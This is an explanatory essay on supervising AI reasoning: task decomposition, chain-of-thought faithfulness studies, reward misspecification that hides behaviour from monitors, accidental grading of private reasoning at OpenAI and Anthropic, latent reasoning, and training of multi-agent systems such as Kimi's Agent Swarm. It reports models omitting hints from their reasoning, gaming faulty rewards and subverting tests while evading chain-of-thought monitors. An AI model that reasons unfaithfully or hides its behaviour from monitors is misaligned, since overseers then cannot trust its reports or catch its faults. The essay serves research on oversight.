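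Some kinds of training on the final score change the parts faster than others. In MuZero, training works backwards through the connections between the networks and directly adjusts the signals that pass along them. When separate calls to a language model exchange text, ordinary reinforcement learning makes some of the words more or less likely. Sheffield and colleagues expect MuZero's kind of training to produce changes with no human meaning much more readily, because reinforcement learning mostly searches among texts close to those the model learned from people. They wanted a test of readability that developers could apply before training starts, so they exclude text that is trained the way MuZero's signals are but count text shaped by reinforcement learning, even if it becomes garbled. A sub-answer can therefore pass the test even if its words no longer have their ordinary meaning.

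Ought expects strong pressure to train systems on a global score, since doing so could almost always improve a system on any one measure. Stuhlmüller and Byun write that this "messes with the meaning of the components". They suggest that a process-based system could include a part that rejects any change that would leave another part without a clear role. A reader replied that the people running the system would have little reason to add such a rule, and thought low cost was a more likely reason for modular systems to survive. A robotic arm, for example, could use general vision and movement networks whose training costs are shared with many other products. That would favour reusable parts, though a developer could still retrain them together for a particular product.

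### Tasks that may not divide

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has worked at start-ups, doubts that people can split hard problems well enough. He was criticising the idealised end point of amplification, in which a person with little time to think hands subquestions to copies of themselves, who can do the same. He compares this to an infinite bureaucracy. In his experience, even well-meaning colleagues struggle to divide intellectual work, because it is so hard to explain what each person needs to know. A business owner and a lawyer will usually write a worse contract together than a business owner who also knows the law. Wentworth presented this as his intuition, and says his considered view is more favourable.

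Wentworth also points to Relay Programming, an experiment in which Ought had people try factored cognition on programming puzzles like those of Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems to solve by computer. Each person worked on a puzzle for a few minutes, wrote notes in a shared document and passed the puzzle on. A participant told him that the notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in five minutes.

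This is evidence that unfinished thinking is hard to hand over, but weaker evidence that self-contained subtasks are. Everyone in the relay received the whole problem and all the earlier notes, whereas a worker in a factored system receives one question already separated from the rest. For example, a worker who reads one paper for the iron review doesn't have to catch up on anyone's half-finished reasoning.

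Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the depth measure, replied that he had expected the relay to go badly. Before it began, he predicted that one of the problems would take the relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone. That is over 250 hours of work, or more than 1,500 people working ten minutes each. He would have been much more optimistic with 30 minutes per person, even on somewhat harder problems.

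Shah also argued that copies of one model have fewer conflicting interests than office workers do. A developer can work out an elaborate way for the copies to cooperate and reuse it for all of them, while a company has to train each employee. There could also be far more AI workers, because 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ workers.

Wentworth accepted the point about shared training and said that researchers should prioritize testing it on people. He found the point about size less convincing, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He also thinks conflicting interests are only part of the problem, because he saw plenty of coordination problems even at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal.

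An engineer in the same discussion explained why this happens in technical projects. A team of ten can design a better device than any one member could, but only because the members keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlaps heavily. A problem with a laser may be easiest to solve by changing the software, and a problem with a chip may disappear when someone realises that the customer needs something slightly different. If separate calls handled the laser, the software and the customer's needs, no single call would contain enough information to find such a solution.

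Wentworth gives production lines and competitive markets as examples of splitting work successfully, and others in the exchange pointed out that companies regularly achieve things no individual could. The disagreement is about how general the method has to be. A developer who wants to summarise books can choose a task that divides naturally, but someone who relies on decomposition to keep advanced AI safe needs it to work on nearly every important problem and its subproblems. A single one that is hard to divide could spoil the result.

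Splitting a problem can also help people find a solution whose parts don't match the pieces of the split. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, came out of work on a list of smaller goals, each a property the method should have. Scott Garrabrant first devised systems that each had one of these properties, then systems that combined several, and finally one that had them all. The finished method doesn't contain a part for each goal, and nobody could have produced it by delegating the goals separately and joining the answers.

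When a task doesn't divide, people may still be able to divide the checking. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, describe breaking problems into subtasks as an approach for tasks that are easy to decompose. For harder questions that cross several fields, they ask specialists only to rule out answers in their own field. A heart specialist may be able to say that an illness isn't a heart condition without knowing what it is. Suppose a question has K possible answers and a specialist, chosen at random, rules one out. If the AI avoids the ruled-out answers in a share q of cases, its estimated accuracy is

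(K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four choices and q = 0.9, this gives an accuracy of 70%. The labels are less informative than correct answers, so an equally precise estimate would need about 3.9 times as many. Yin and colleagues also use the estimate as a training signal, but this is outcome supervision because the estimate covers only final answers.

### The work of checking

Even when a task divides well, checking the parts can take a lot of work. The book summaries were relatively easy to check, because a passage contained most of what a labeler needed to judge its summary. In a harder example from Byrnes, an AI designing an airplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This might be an excellent question, but a supervisor can't tell without knowing a good deal about metallurgy and the design so far.

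The AI learns to print whatever scores highest, so the supervisor has to do more than confirm that a proposal is reasonable. They have to be able to pick the one useful proposal out of perhaps a million that sound similar, which Byrnes argues could eventually require redoing much of the project. If the supervisor checks only a small random share of the steps, they have to do this less often, but each check is just as difficult.

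A supervisor also cannot judge whether an AI already knows the information it requests. Suppose the lidar AI says it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit on laser intensity and proposes to buy a safety standard for $225. The supervisor can judge whether a person would be unsure, but the AI may already know the answer. Training would then favour requests that look useful to a supervisor, whether or not they tell the AI anything new.

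Judging steps in advance can also rule out good ideas that people don't understand. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that few human experts would have considered. A supervisor who graded that move before the game continued would probably have marked it down. Byrnes expects losses like this to become very large as AI improves, perhaps so large that a closely supervised system couldn't do anything significant. He bases this on a particular view of how future AI will work, which he says may not hold for language models. Radhakrishnan and colleagues lost accuracy by separating contexts, but their questions were short, so we can infer little from that result about how much supervision would reduce performance on a long project.

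### Acceptable parts, unacceptable whole

A supervisor can approve every sub-answer and still end up with a bad result. Suppose one call looks for the cheapest suitable laser for a lidar and finds one with half the usual power, which is enough if the detector is sensitive. Another call looks for the cheapest suitable detector and finds one that works well with a laser of normal power. Both answers are correct, but a lidar built from the two parts would miss distant objects.

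Whoever grades the final combination can catch this if both sub-answers state their assumptions. If the laser call returns only a part number and a price, nothing in the final call's context reveals the conflict. A better split would have set the required power first and included it in both subquestions, but someone would have had to know in advance that the two choices depended on each other.

Combining answers can also favour the wrong ones. Wentworth imagines a worker deep in a large tree who ignores the assigned question and instead returns an urgent message, with a persuasive argument, for whoever asked the original question. Each worker above may reasonably decide that the message is too important to leave out. If one worker in 1,000 writes something like this, a tree with 1,024 workers at its lowest level has about a 64% chance of producing at least one such message there. Even though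 every worker is trying to help, the most persuasive messages get furthest up the tree, whether or not they are true.

People often discover such faults by testing the finished product. Karnofsky's version of process supervision allows this. If a prototype of the lidar fails, the AI can read the test results and propose replacing the detector, and a supervisor can judge that proposal in advance. But the failure doesn't change the grades for the earlier choices of laser and detector, so the AI can use it only as information for its next step.

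## What supervising reasoning text leaves unseen

A supervisor who reads everything a model writes sees far more of the work than one who reads only sub-answers, but the text may not describe the computation that produced the answer. In their 2022 comparison of process and outcome feedback, Uesato and colleagues cautioned that written traces do not necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning, because most of it happens in the network's activations. They made an exception for strictly modular systems, and they thought the warning mattered most in domains where a model might deceive people.

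The exception makes sense because a modular system's log accurately records what passed between the parts. When the reasoning happens within a single context, nothing in the design makes a written step match the calculation it appears to report.

Lindsey and colleagues found a mismatch between how Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers and how it said it had added them. When the model added 36 and 59, one path through its activations estimated the sum, another computed the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. A grader could correctly approve every line of that explanation without learning anything about how the model adds.

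### How often reasoning models mention a hint

One way to measure the mismatch is to count how often the reasoning mentions a planted hint that changed the answer.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this test to two reasoning models. As *Lie to Me* recounts, the researchers added six types of hints to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Training on final answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing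 so less than 2% of the time.

*Lie to Me*, by Richard Young, extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download:

1. Ask each model 498 questions without a hint.
2. Ask each question again with each of the six hints, all pointing to the same randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to that answer.
4. Have another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

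The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the size of a model predicted almost none of the variation. The type of hint mattered a good deal:

| What the hint told the model | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
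| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which put the wrong answer at the top of the list, changed too few answers to compare. Models disclosed hints that resembled cheating more often than they disclosed social pressure. This is a problem for a supervisor because ordinary users often state their opinions but seldom supply answers obtained by cheating.

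The exact percentages are not very reliable. A second method, which combined a keyword search with a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% for the same cases, and 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the difference comes from his more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Both studies still found many cases where the reasoning left out something that had changed the answer.

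A grader who reads only the final answer would miss much more than one who reads the private reasoning. A keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93% of its private reasoning and in none of its final answers.

Models also write unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to standard test questions. For example, a model might answer Yes both when asked whether The Shins formed before Paramore and when asked whether Paramore formed before The Shins, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

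### Incomplete reasoning and unfaithful reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. A transformer does many things in parallel, so any written account has to leave most of them out. They ran the hint test on three fairly small models and, like earlier researchers, found that it classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same reasoning, including one that makes a model unlearn a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. For one of the models, at least half of the supposedly unfaithful records they could check passed this test.

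Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning 16 times per question. One model mentioned the professor at least once in close to 90% of cases, which they take as a sign that many omissions come from limited space. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference when the hint came as a tag or a visual mark.

Repeated sampling is weak evidence, however, because more attempts make at least one mention of the hint more likely, even if the model rarely mentions it. If each attempt has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. A supervisor normally reads one attempt and would miss the hint nine times out of ten.

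Whether an omission is innocent may not matter much to someone grading the text. Zaman and Srivastava found that reasoning could carry part of a hint's influence to the answer without mentioning the hint, as the false date for Paramore would.

### When a task needs the text

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that most hint tests use hints that are too easy. A model can use a hint such as a professor's opinion without writing anything down, so there is no reason to expect its written reasoning to mention the hint. The text should reveal more when the model needs to write out its reasoning to complete the task.

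To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, a note in a software project gives the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR attached the clues to mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without help, and asked for a number instead of making the problems multiple choice. A correct answer therefore almost certainly meant the model had used the clue.

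METR examined 21,272 attempts with clues that the models couldn't work out without writing. It found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out, and even those may have been labelling mistakes. METR also copied three simple hints from Anthropic's earlier tests, and every model could use those without any written reasoning.

This standard is looser than Anthropic's. A model could write that it had learned in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then carry out the rest of the clue's arithmetic, and still pass. Under a stricter standard that required the reasoning to mention the clue itself, the models were unreliable even with difficult clues. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. That prompt may also have made the models mention clues more often,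 so METR tested other prompts designed to make them hide their reasoning. The results held up under modest pressure to hide it.

A supervisor may care less about whether the reasoning text is complete than about whether it reveals the behaviour. METR therefore gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it to decide whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of clue use and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. These rates are impressive, but if cheating were rare, most flagged solutions would be honest. Among 10,000 solutions of which 100 used a clue, o3 would flag about 99 of the 100 and about 376 honest ones.

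OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 with 13 evaluations. Reading the reasoning worked much better than reading only actions and answers, and models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger model's ability while being easier to monitor, though it needed more computation. One test of whether models reveal that they are flattering the user still gave very poor results, which fits the low rates for social pressure in *Lie to Me*.

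### What training does to the text

A grade used in training also changes what the model writes later. Penalizing bad reasoning can remove its mention and leave the behaviour.

Deliberate grading is only one source of pressure. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, summarizes four ways in which Korbak and colleagues think readable reasoning could disappear:

- Long training on outcomes may move the text away from ordinary language, since nothing in the reward favours words that people can read.
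- Training aimed at the reasoning shapes the text directly.
- Training on final answers shapes the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both.
- New designs may let models reason without writing.

A developer who never grades reasoning therefore avoids only one of these. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, show how badly training can go when the reward covers only the output. They trained three models on three tasks, using rewards that contradicted the tasks. One prompt set a word limit, but the model earned reward only for exceeding it. Another asked for a fair comparison of two responses that people had rated equally good, but the model earned reward for favouring the one from Google's Gemini. In a programming task, the model earned reward for solutions that passed some but not all of the tests.

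By the end of training, the models did what the faulty reward favoured in 87% of cases on average. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of those cases. In the word-limit task, the reasoning was mostly about how to stay within the limit, but the output could be three times the permitted length. In some of the programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A more capable monitor helped only where the reasoning contained evidence of the behaviour, such as a draft of the faulty program.

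Some of this reasoning still affected the output. Yan and Hewitt gave it to the original model, which had never received the faulty reward, and let that model write the response. When given the uninformative reasoning from the word-limit task, the model exceeded the limit about as often as when given reasoning that openly stated the aim of writing too much. The uninformative reasoning had this effect by listing many topics to cover, so a reader would have to notice that the list was too long for the limit.

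These rewards directly contradicted the prompt, which is more extreme than an ordinary flaw in a grader. But removing the word limit from the prompt eliminated the contradiction and made the reasoning easier to monitor for only one of the three models.

Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had another model study which outputs earned high rewards and describe what seemed to be rewarded. They trained the original model again, showing it this description in half its attempts, and updated its weights as if the description had not been there. The model learned to state the aim in its reasoning, and the monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%. But the monitor also raised more false alarms about models trained with the correct reward, especially on the task of comparing responses.

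Even a routine training setting might affect whether a model's written reasoning matches what it does. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in programming tasks. The reasoning matched the model's actions in the run without a common penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour, but not in the run with it. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference could be due to chance.

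### OpenAI's position from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (May 2023), which announced the results of Lightman and colleagues, presents step-by-step grading as a safety method as well as a way to get more right answers. It argues that the method directly trains a model to produce a chain of thought "endorsed by humans". It also predicts that such reasoning would be easier to interpret, because the model would follow a process that people had approved. Safety methods often reduce performance, but this one improved it, at least in mathematics.

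The experiment didn't test the safety argument. The model that wrote the solutions was never trained on the grades, so the results couldn't show how such training would change its text.

By 2025, OpenAI was using private reasoning as evidence of misbehaviour. In a post that year on chain-of-thought monitoring, it described an agent that had to complete unfinished programs so that they passed all their tests. A monitor that could read the agent's reasoning was very good at spotting attempts to subvert the tests. During training, the agent found two tricks that affected nearly all the training tasks.

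OpenAI staff also co-wrote the paper by Korbak and colleagues with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. In December 2025, OpenAI described the chain of thought as "a private space" where a model can think what it likes without punishment. OpenAI explained that training on results reinforces whatever reasoning best helps the model reach a good answer, so the text should contain the thinking that matters. In two of its large training runs, the reasoning became easier to monitor at first and then changed little. OpenAI cautioned that results might differ in much larger runs.

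### Accidental grading in 2026

Private reasoning can reach graders even when a developer intends to keep it from them. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Redwood Research reports that the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed reasoning in far fewer Opus 4.6 episodes, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether preventing this was a priority.

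Exposure means only that the grader could read the reasoning, which may not have changed the grade. To test whether it did, Redwood Research suggests altering the reasoning, leaving the rest of the record alone and seeing whether the reward changes. It also thinks a person who read 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the main error. If that error affected 8% of episodes, the chance of seeing at least one affected episode is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. The earlier error affected less than 0.01% of episodes, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding one.

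Redwood Research called Anthropic's processes inadequate but noted that the company's safety case for these models did not depend much on monitoring their reasoning. The exposure also didn't make Opus 4's reasoning useless. In METR's 2025 study, Opus 4 nearly always either mentioned a difficult clue or showed how it had worked the clue out. The exposure may still have made its reasoning somewhat less useful, since no version trained without it exists for comparison.

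In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some graders had been able to read the private reasoning of recent models during training. It found this by building a system to detect such grading and running it on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* names GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant among these models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5% of episodes.

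OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grades, and the models' scores on monitoring tests stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and saw no effect on the monitoring score. In separate experiments, it deliberately graded reasoning. Nearly all of these experiments involved more affected samples than the training of any released model, but the amounts of grading tested were still too small to change the text features OpenAI measured.

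Redwood Research mostly agreed with this analysis, which removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident had caused. Its remaining doubt is about rare statements. If a model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes and the grader marked it down only then, that would be 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 in every million episodes. (The review's own multiplication gives ten times as many.) OpenAI's two main measurements would probably miss such a small effect, but over a very large training run the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood Research estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the grading had suppressed signs of this kind.

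The review also warns against focusing too much on accidental grading. Training on outputs can spill over into reasoning, and new models often learn from text written by older ones, including any bad habits in it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He attributes this mainly to spillover, because Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between the space for thinking and the space for answering.

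### Whether the two positions conflict

OpenAI's 2023 announcement concerned solution steps, while its later practice concerns private reasoning. A developer can grade solution steps and leave private reasoning alone without contradiction. In mathematics, a reward for correct steps mostly agrees with a reward for the correct answer. Yan and Hewitt cite work suggesting that reasoning becomes harder to monitor when the two rewards conflict.

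OpenAI's 2023 safety argument is harder to reconcile with its later view. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI treated human approval of a chain of thought as a sign that the model was following a good process. But to catch a model misbehaving by reading its reasoning, people need it to be free to write things nobody would approve. Training it to write only approved text could remove the evidence. OpenAI has therefore changed its position on what makes reasoning text useful for safety, though it could still grade mathematics solutions as it did in 2023.

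Even if a grader reads only the polished solution, training on the grades may still affect the private reasoning before it, because the same weights produce both. This spillover makes the two harder to separate in practice.

### Reasoning in hidden states

A model can also do its intermediate reasoning without writing words. In latent reasoning, the model passes hidden states, which are lists of numbers, from one step to the next instead of writing tokens. This can save computation, and a hidden state can hold much more information than a token. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. A hidden state of 768 numbers, each reliable to 4 bits, could carry 3,072 bits.

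A grader can't mark a hidden state right or wrong by reading it. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) uses "process supervision" for methods that tie hidden states to written steps during training. In one method, the model replaces the first few steps of a written solution with hidden states and has to predict the remaining steps from them. In another, a separate decoder has to reconstruct each written step from the matching hidden state.

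Chen and colleagues tested these ideas with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on school mathematics problems. When they trained it only on final answers, hidden states gave no advantage over answering immediately, because little of the training signal got past the first state. Tying the states to written steps worked much better. Models also tended to be more accurate when a decoder could recover more of the written steps from their hidden states.

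These methods need written solutions to learn from, and a decoder's text is only a reconstruction. It may read like a sound step while omitting something else in the hidden state that affects the answer. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) reaches a less pessimistic conclusion about monitoring, that the structure of the task and access to a model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is in words. But someone who has only the model's text output could not read reasoning that isn't in words.

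A decomposition stays partly readable even when the reasoning within a call is hidden. If a call in the iron review reasons entirely in hidden states and then returns "This paper reports a randomised trial", a supervisor can still check that sentence against the paper. They can also grade the list of questions and how the final call combined the answers.

This holds only while the calls exchange text. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that developers could also let agents communicate through hidden states, keep shared memories in that form, or give one agent part of another's stored activations. It asks AI companies to report regularly on whether their designs allow this, with outside checks, and to include internal prototypes.

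## Agents that divide tasks and also reason in text

Many current AI products divide a task among several model calls, each of which also reasons at length. These products consist of agents, language models that use tools such as web search in a loop until they finish a task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system partly by its ability to split a goal into subtasks, and excludes models that write a chain of thought but take no action. By that definition, every agentic system decomposes tasks, whether or not anyone gives feedback on how it does so.

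### One question through a team of agents

Suppose a user who takes thyroid medicine asks a research assistant whether iron supplements would help with tiredness. A typical system handles the question like this:

1. A lead agent reads the question, writes private reasoning about it and sends out three assignments: find out whether iron helps with tiredness, what side effects it has, and whether it interferes with thyroid medicine.
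2. Three subagents each receive one assignment in a context of their own. Each alternates private reasoning with web searches, then returns a short report.
3. The lead agent reads the three reports, reasons again and writes the answer.

Anthropic's Research feature follows this pattern. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a lead agent that plans a strategy and launches subagents to search in parallel, and another agent that handles citations. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that the subagents have "their own context windows" and summarize their findings for the lead agent.

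If c stands for private reasoning and r for a report, the three stages are:

- Plan: q → c₀, (q₁, q₂, q₃)
- Research: qᵢ → cᵢ, rᵢ, for each i from 1 to 3
- Answer: q, (q₁, r₁), (q₂, r₂), (q₃, r₃) → c₄, a

This is the split, answer and combine procedure with a chain of thought added to every call. The lead agent never reads c₁, c₂ or c₃. If the subagent looking into side effects finds a serious one and wrongly dismisses it in c₂, neither the lead agent nor a supervisor who reads only the reports will find out.

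A developer can attach feedback at several places:

| Place | What the supervisor compares | A fault this could catch | Type of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | The question and the three assignments | No assignment covers the thyroid medicine | Decomposition |
| Each of the three reports | The assignment, the report and its sources | The report misstates a study | Decomposition |
| The combination | The three reports and the final answer | The answer omits a warning from one of the reports | Decomposition |
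| Each of the five chains of thought | The reasoning and what the agent had read | The agent dismisses a study for no good reason | Reasoning text |
| The final answer | The answer and an answer key or a user's rating | The advice is wrong | Outcome |

A supervisor can grade the lead agent's final answer on recomposition (whether it follows from the reports) or on outcome (whether it is correct). An answer can pass either check and fail the other. For example, an answer that accurately repeats a false report can pass the first and fail the second.

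A developer who leaves private reasoning ungraded, to keep it useful for monitoring, can still grade the plan, the reports and the combination. However, the lead agent probably drafts its plan in c₀, so training on the plan will affect that private reasoning too.

### Four combinations of feedback

A developer can grade an agent's task decomposition, its reasoning text, both, or neither. Here "grading" includes giving a model examples to imitate.

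*ParaAgent* (2026) trains a small model to imitate records of a multi-agent system's work. These records presumably teach it both to divide work and to reason, since the trained model alternates reasoning with up to three simultaneous tool calls. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) checks every component's output, including the list of subtasks, but not any reasoning behind that output. The labelers of PRM800K graded lines of reasoning by a single model that had no subtasks to delegate. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a lead agent that learns to delegate mainly from the quality of the final result.

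| | Reasoning text graded | Reasoning text not graded |
|---|---|---|
| **Decomposition graded** | *ParaAgent*, first stage of training. The supervisor learns how closely the model reproduces a team's records, but not whether the records were sound. | Bhat's component checks. The supervisor learns which component broke a rule, but not how a model inside it reached its output. |
| **Decomposition not graded** | The reward model trained on PRM800K. The supervisor learns where a written solution first goes wrong. | *Kimi K2.5*, by the end of the lead agent's training. The supervisor learns whether the whole team succeeded. |

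The book-summarising system would fall in the same cell as Bhat's, because labelers graded the summaries of separate passages but not any reasoning behind them.

### A division of labour trained on results

Moonshot AI's Agent Swarm seems to divide tasks the most thoroughly of the four systems. *Kimi K2.5*, the company's web announcement of the model, gives a limit of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls per task. The lead agent decides how many subagents to create, what each should do and when, without roles defined in advance.

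During this training, Moonshot updates only the lead agent. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the training method treats their reports as outside information, like search results. Moonshot chose this design because the final result is a poor guide to which agents performed well. In its words, "a correct final answer does not guarantee flawless subagent execution", and a wrong answer doesn't mean that every subagent failed. Training all the agents at once also risked instability.

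The lead agent's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The main part of the reward, r_perf, measures the success and quality of the final result. The developers added r_parallel, which rewards creating subagents, because a lead agent may otherwise do everything itself. But r_parallel also encourages the lead agent to create many subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents complete. Over the course of training, the developers reduce the weights on these two rewards, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero, which leaves only r_perf.

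Neither temporary reward depends on whether the subtasks were the right ones. A subagent can easily complete a pointless assignment, such as checking whether a web page is in English.

In the iron question, a reward for the result can favor a faulty plan over a complete one. Suppose the lead agent forgets to ask about thyroid medicine, but the subagent researching side effects happens to find a warning about it and the final answer is correct. Kimi's training subtracts the average reward for the question from each attempt's reward. If this is the only success in four attempts, and success is worth 1 and failure 0, its advantage is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Training then makes everything the lead agent wrote in that attempt more likely, including the faulty plan. An attempt with a complete plan that failed because a subagent misread a study would get −0.25. A supervisor grading the plans would have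 ranked that attempt higher.

Moonshot also limits how long an attempt can take, and this does give the lead agent some feedback on how it splits the work. The limit applies to "critical steps", which count only the slowest subagent in each stage:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t))

Here S_main(t) is the number of steps the lead agent takes in stage t, and S_sub,i(t) is the number taken by subagent i. Suppose the three iron searches take 12, 20 and 9 steps, and the lead agent takes one step to launch them and one to answer. The team takes 43 steps in total but only 1 + 20 + 1 = 22 critical steps. Dividing the longest search into two of 10 steps each would reduce the critical steps to 14, while adding ten pointless five-step searches would leave them at 22. The limit therefore favours balanced splits but doesn't reward pointless searches. However, it treats two plans that take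 equally long the same, even if only one covers the thyroid medicine.

*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct teams of agents, shows that the number of agents at work is a poor measure of how well a task was divided. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once on average, yet it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The time saved depended on whether the lead agent avoided repeated work and unnecessary waiting.

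Keeping the subagents fixed helps with supervision, though Moonshot doesn't emphasize this. Ought worried that training every part of MuZero on one score could change what the parts' outputs mean. A fixed subagent can't learn to give its reports a private meaning that helps the lead agent score well. The lead agent can still learn to word its assignments in odd ways if the resulting reports lead to better answers.

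Moonshot does influence reasoning text elsewhere in its training. In alternating phases, the model gets no reward for a correct answer that exceeds a token budget, provided it already solves that problem often enough. When the developers tried this on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, output became 25–30% shorter with almost no loss of performance, and repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much rarer. Nobody graded whether each step was right, but Korbak and colleagues count training that shortens reasoning as direct supervision, and some of the missing text might have been useful to a monitor.

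### What the results show about teams

Moonshot compared the swarm with a single Kimi K2.5 agent on two public tests of web research and one of its own:

| Test | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many items) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On BrowseComp, letting the single agent discard its history as its context filled up raised its score by 14.3 points, to 74.9%. The swarm gained 17.8 points, so most of its gain may come from keeping contexts short rather than from dividing the work well. The swarm's large gain on Moonshot's own test is unsurprising, because the tasks were designed to reward parallel work. On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster.

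Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm* gives much lower BrowseComp scores, 15.9% for one agent and 33.3% for the swarm, but doesn't name the model or settings. The size of the gain evidently depends on the set-up. The product now runs on a newer model, Kimi K3, with up to 300 subagents, and uses far more of a customer's credits than an ordinary agent. Checking 300 subagent reports at five minutes each would take a person 25 hours.

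Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* (June 2025) also reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test, presumably in relative terms, such as a rise from 30% to 57%. The team did especially well on questions with many independent parts, such as finding all the board members of a group of companies. The figure compares finished work, so it doesn't show whether anyone graded the plans or the subagents' reports.

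Developers have published little about how they train such teams. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey from May, found that Kimi was the only industrial system in its sample whose developer had publicly disclosed training the lead agent with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Codex lets programmers run several agents in parallel, but the survey does not infer from the product how OpenAI trained it.

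Training can also replace a team of agents with a single agent. *ParaAgent* used a multi-agent system to generate 10,906 records and trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate them. It then applied reinforcement learning with a reward based on the answer, and scored an attempt −0.5 if it ran out of turns without answering. The trained model works alone for up to 15 turns of reasoning and tool calls. It may still divide work as the team did, but a supervisor no longer has separate workers' reports to check.

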